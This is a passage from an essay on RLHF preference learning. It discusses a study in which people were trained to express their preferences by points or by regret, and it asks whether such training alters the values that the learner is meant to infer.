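These remedies all try to improve the learner's model of the person. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead changed how people answer, so that their answers would fit the learner's existing assumptions.

Their participants watched pairs of short clips from a game in which a delivery van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They said which clip they preferred. A learner has to assume what such a preference is based on, which could be the points scored in the clip or the regret, in the technical sense, of the driver's decisions.

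Suppose one van makes three moves away from its destination and picks up a coin, while another makes three moves towards its destination. The first scores −2 and the second −3, so a person who judges by points prefers the first. But the first van is now six moves further from its destination than the second, and its decisions have lost it 5 points compared with driving straight there. The second van's decisions have lost it no points, so a person who judges by technical regret prefers the second. If a learner assumes the person is using one measure when they are using the other, it will infer that they like coins much more, or much less, than they do.

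In one experiment, the researchers showed either the points or the technical regret beside each clip, without telling people to use the figure. The two groups had 39 and 43 people, and a control group of 42 saw no figures. In another, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and base their preferences on it, with ten people in each group. In both experiments, people's answers matched the intended basis significantly more closely than the control group's did. Changing only the wording of the question also had an effect, but not for every basis in every setting.

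Following the taught method more closely didn't always lead to a better reward function. Answers from people trained to use technical regret more often led the learner to infer a reward function that produced near-optimal driving, but answers from people trained to use points led to comparatively poor results. The training was also hard to carry over to a new game, in which a spaceship had to reach the Earth. People trained to use points still did so to some extent, but those trained to use technical regret followed it no more closely than untrained people did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the method and then a new game had tired them out.

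The researchers say they aim to change how people express their preferences, not the reward function behind them. This is a reasonable aim. If Maya and the learner both use "better" to mean "closer to the best available decision", her answers become easier to interpret, whatever she wants. In the experiments, the researchers taught everyone the reward function, a set of points, so they knew what people were supposed to value. Nobody can set Maya's values this way, and training meant to change her answers might change what she thinks of her mornings.

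If a trainer teaches her to judge each morning by how pleasant it was from 6.30 to 7.30, she will probably stop calling her lie-ins mistakes. If the trainer teaches her to compare each morning with the best one she could have had, she may call more of her lie-ins mistakes than before. A learner that knows which method she is using can allow for the difference, as long as she uses the method only to answer questions. If she also starts to live by it, her answers will fit the learner's model perfectly, but they will describe the values the training gave her.

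People may also adjust their answers without training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were teaching a machine sometimes overrode their judgement to give it the norms they thought it should have. Maya might tell a learner that she regrets every cake because she thinks a machine ought to encourage healthy eating, even though she regrets none of them.

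To look for such changes, researchers could train one group to use points and another to use technical regret, then infer a reward function from each group with the matching model. If people's values had stayed the same, the two reward functions should roughly agree. A clear difference would suggest that at least one kind of training had changed what people wanted, or that people hadn't learned their assigned method properly. But agreement wouldn't prove that their values were unchanged, because both kinds of training might have shifted them in the same direction.
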